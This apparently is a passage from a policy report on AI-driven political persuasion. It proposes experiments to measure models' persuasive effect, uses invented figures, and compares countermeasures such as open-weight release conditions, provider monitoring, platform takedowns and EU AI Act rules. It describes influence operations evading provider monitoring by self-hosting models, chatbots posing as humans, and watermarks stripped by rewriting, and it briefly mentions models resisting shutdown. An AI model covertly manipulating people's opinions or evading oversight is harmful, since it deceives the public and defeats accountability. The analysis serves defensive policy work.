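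A Google DeepMind test design could serve as a starting point. The company told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and it later published the method (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers record people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to a source without AI, a model instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give people a chance to act on them, and explain the experiment. The design separates how well a model manipulates people from how often it tries to. For open-weight models, only the first matters much, because a user can train the model to try every time.

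The testers would also need to tune the model for persuasion, or they would miss gains like the 3 points that a reward model added to Llama-3.1-8B.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new small model. Testers measure its persuasive effect before and after tuning, and do the same for the most persuasive model that is already free to download. The figures in this example are invented.

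| Persuasive effect (points) | New model | Best free model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| After persuasion tuning | 10.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

The new model can move people by 10.5 points, which sounds alarming, but a propagandist could already manage 9.0 without it. What its release adds is

10.5 − 9.0 = 1.5 points

Detecting a gap this small takes a large experiment. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, testers need about 4,800 participants per model to measure the gap to within a point either way. If testers also asked for participants' opinions beforehand, the unexplained variation might fall to 15 points, and they would need only about 1,700 per model. A large developer could easily afford that. The tuning would cost more, but testers could reuse much of it from one model to the next.

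The next step is to estimate how much harm the gap would cause. The operation in the earlier example reaches a million people, gets 1 per cent of them to talk, and keeps 40 per cent of the effect after a month. It would achieve a total opinion change of 36,000 points with the free model and 42,000 with the new one, so the release adds 6,000. If the new model is also better at starting conversations and gets 2 per cent of people to talk, the total rises to 84,000 and the release adds 48,000 points, eight times as much. A test that pays everyone to take part would miss most of this added harm, so testers would also have to measure how many people choose to talk and how long they stay.

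Comparing new models with the best free model can miss a gradual increase in persuasiveness. If five developers in turn release a model that is 1.5 points more persuasive than the last, every model passes, but the best free model goes from 9.0 points to 16.5. Google DeepMind's policy allows this kind of reasoning, because the company counts the added risk of a release as low if similar models with few safeguards are already available. Anthropic has promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what competitors have released. A regulator could catch the gradual increase by also comparing each new model with a fixed one, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

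Somebody would also have to keep testing old models, because tuning methods improve after release. A public body like the UK's AI Security Institute could retest the most downloaded open models every year. It couldn't recall them, but it would learn how persuasive a chatbot an amateur could now build. It would have to keep its testing tools secure, because a standard testing kit would contain the reward model that most propagandists lack.

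### Measures that don't depend on a persuasion test

Most other proposals try to control how people obtain or use AI. The table shows how six of them apply to three cases: an influence operation that uses a frontier model on its developer's servers, one that runs a small model on its own machines, and a state broadcaster that uses AI openly or behind the scenes.

| Measure | Hosted frontier model | Self-hosted small model | State broadcaster | Cost to lawful political speech |
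|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on releasing weights | No effect | Could limit future models, but not existing copies | Little effect, since it can hire writers | Small campaigns and researchers lose free tools |
| Monitoring by AI providers | Strong | No effect | Can close its AI accounts, but not its channels | Companies inspect and restrict political conversations |
| Platform action on fake accounts | Useful | Useful | No effect on its official channels | Anonymous critics may lose accounts |
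| Ban on manipulative AI (Article 5) | Can deter companies that operate in the EU | Hard to enforce, especially abroad | Rarely covers open advocacy | Vague wording may deter legitimate campaigns |
| Disclosure duties (Article 50) | Providers can build them in | Operators can ignore them | An editor's approval may remove the duty to label text | Honest speakers carry labels that liars avoid |
| Public resilience | Some help | Some help | Some help | May breed distrust of accurate information |

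### Conditions on open weights

A government could require a model to pass a test like the one above before its developer publishes the weights. If the model failed, the developer might have to keep it on its own servers or give access only to vetted researchers. The test would come before publication because no one has control over the model after that.

For persuasion, though, that moment has largely passed. Blocking the model in the example would deny a propagandist 1.5 points and leave the other 9.0. It would also keep the model from everyone else, including a local party that can't afford a commercial service and a newspaper that doesn't want to send its sources' documents to an AI company. A European or American rule wouldn't stop Alibaba from publishing the next Qwen in China. Conditions on release would make more sense for a model that could run whole campaigns by itself, if no free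 model could already do so.

### Monitoring by providers and platforms

OpenAI prefers to watch for misuse after release, and its threat reports show that this can expose operations that no test would have predicted. But an operator who gets caught can switch to a self-hosted model, as CopyCop did after its early use of OpenAI's models.

Monitoring also mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10 million accounts discuss politics with a chatbot and 1,000 of them belong to influence operations. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Human reviewers could clear most of the false alarms, but only by reading the political conversations of thousands of ordinary users.

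Some companies avoid having to tell good uses from bad by forbidding both. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of use, Midjourney's rules prohibit using its image generator to make pictures for political campaigns. This applies to pictures for a council candidate's honest leaflet as well as to fake photographs.

Anthropic tries to distinguish harmful election requests from harmless ones. In its test of 300 of each, Mythos 5.1 declined nearly all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The result is impressive, but the test covers requests whose wording reveals their purpose. A request for ten short comments in favour of a new tax looks harmless, and the comments become an influence operation only when somebody posts them under ten invented names.

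Social media platforms are better placed to see the ten names. They can look for accounts that share devices, post in sync or follow one another in unusual patterns, and remove them regardless of which model wrote the text. Of the measures in the table, this one does the most against a self-hosted small model because it targets the operation's access to an audience rather than the model. Platforms have already removed many such networks quickly.

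It doesn't cover private messages that platforms can't read, or websites like CopyCop's that need no social media account. Detection may also become harder as AI gives each fake account its own voice and daily habits. Platforms could respond by requiring proof of identity, but that would hurt dissidents and whistleblowers, who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and in some countries it would give the government a list of its critics.

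### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Two parts of the EU's AI Act apply regardless of how much compute a model took to train, and both cover open-source systems. One of them, Article 5, has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

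A chatbot might pose as a student and use accurate statistics to argue for lower tuition fees. The false identity is deceptive and may change someone's vote, but it would be hard to show that accurate statistics impaired anyone's ability to decide, or that supporting lower fees is a significant harm. A chatbot that told people the wrong polling day would violate the ban much more clearly. The ban therefore covers the worst manipulation but not most covert persuasion.

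Legislators could widen the rule by dropping the condition about harm. But ordinary campaigns also use emotional appeals, selective facts and carefully chosen audiences, so a regulator would have to decide which of them had gone too far. Governments in power would have an interest in those decisions. Either version would be hard to enforce, since the EU can fine a company with customers in Europe but has little power over someone running a server in Moscow.

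### Disclosure duties

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires openness about the use of AI, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The July 2026 amendment gave developers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally must label deepfakes and any AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest.

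The duty to label text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception spares ordinary journalism pointless labels, but it also helps propagandists who run what look like news sites. DiResta mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who used Claude to produce articles. A broadcaster with real editors can avoid the label by having one of them approve the text.

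A covert operator will break the rule, and can remove most marks from text by having another model rewrite it. Even if everyone complied, persuasion might not weaken much, since a warning made no detectable difference in the study of conspiracy beliefs.

Disclosure rules also let people decide whether to enter a conversation with an AI at all. If a chatbot claims to be human, authorities can prove a violation without measuring its effect on anyone's opinions. But the burden falls on those who comply, since a charity that labels its appeal as AI-written may lose readers who distrust AI, while an influence operation that sends the same text without a label keeps them.

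### Public resilience

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cite society's defences as a reason to treat persuasion less stringently than other dangers. These defences could include teaching people how influence operations work, warning them about a campaign before it reaches them, and supporting news outlets they trust. Because such measures act on the audience, they don't depend on finding the operator or knowing which model it uses.

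They are also the only measure in the table that would help much against a state broadcaster that operates openly. Governments have tried stronger methods unrelated to AI. In March 2022 the EU used sanctions to ban broadcasts by RT and Sputnik, which raised objections about press freedom. Rules about language models would not take away a state broadcaster's regular audience.

Resilience training has not been shown to work against a good chatbot, whose false claims people can barely tell from its true ones. Teaching people to resist every fluent argument with facts in it would make them harder to manipulate, but also harder to inform. Researchers could test for this by training a random half of participants, then having chatbots argue for true and false positions in conversations with all of them. A programme worth paying for would reduce the effect of the false arguments much more than that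 of the true ones.
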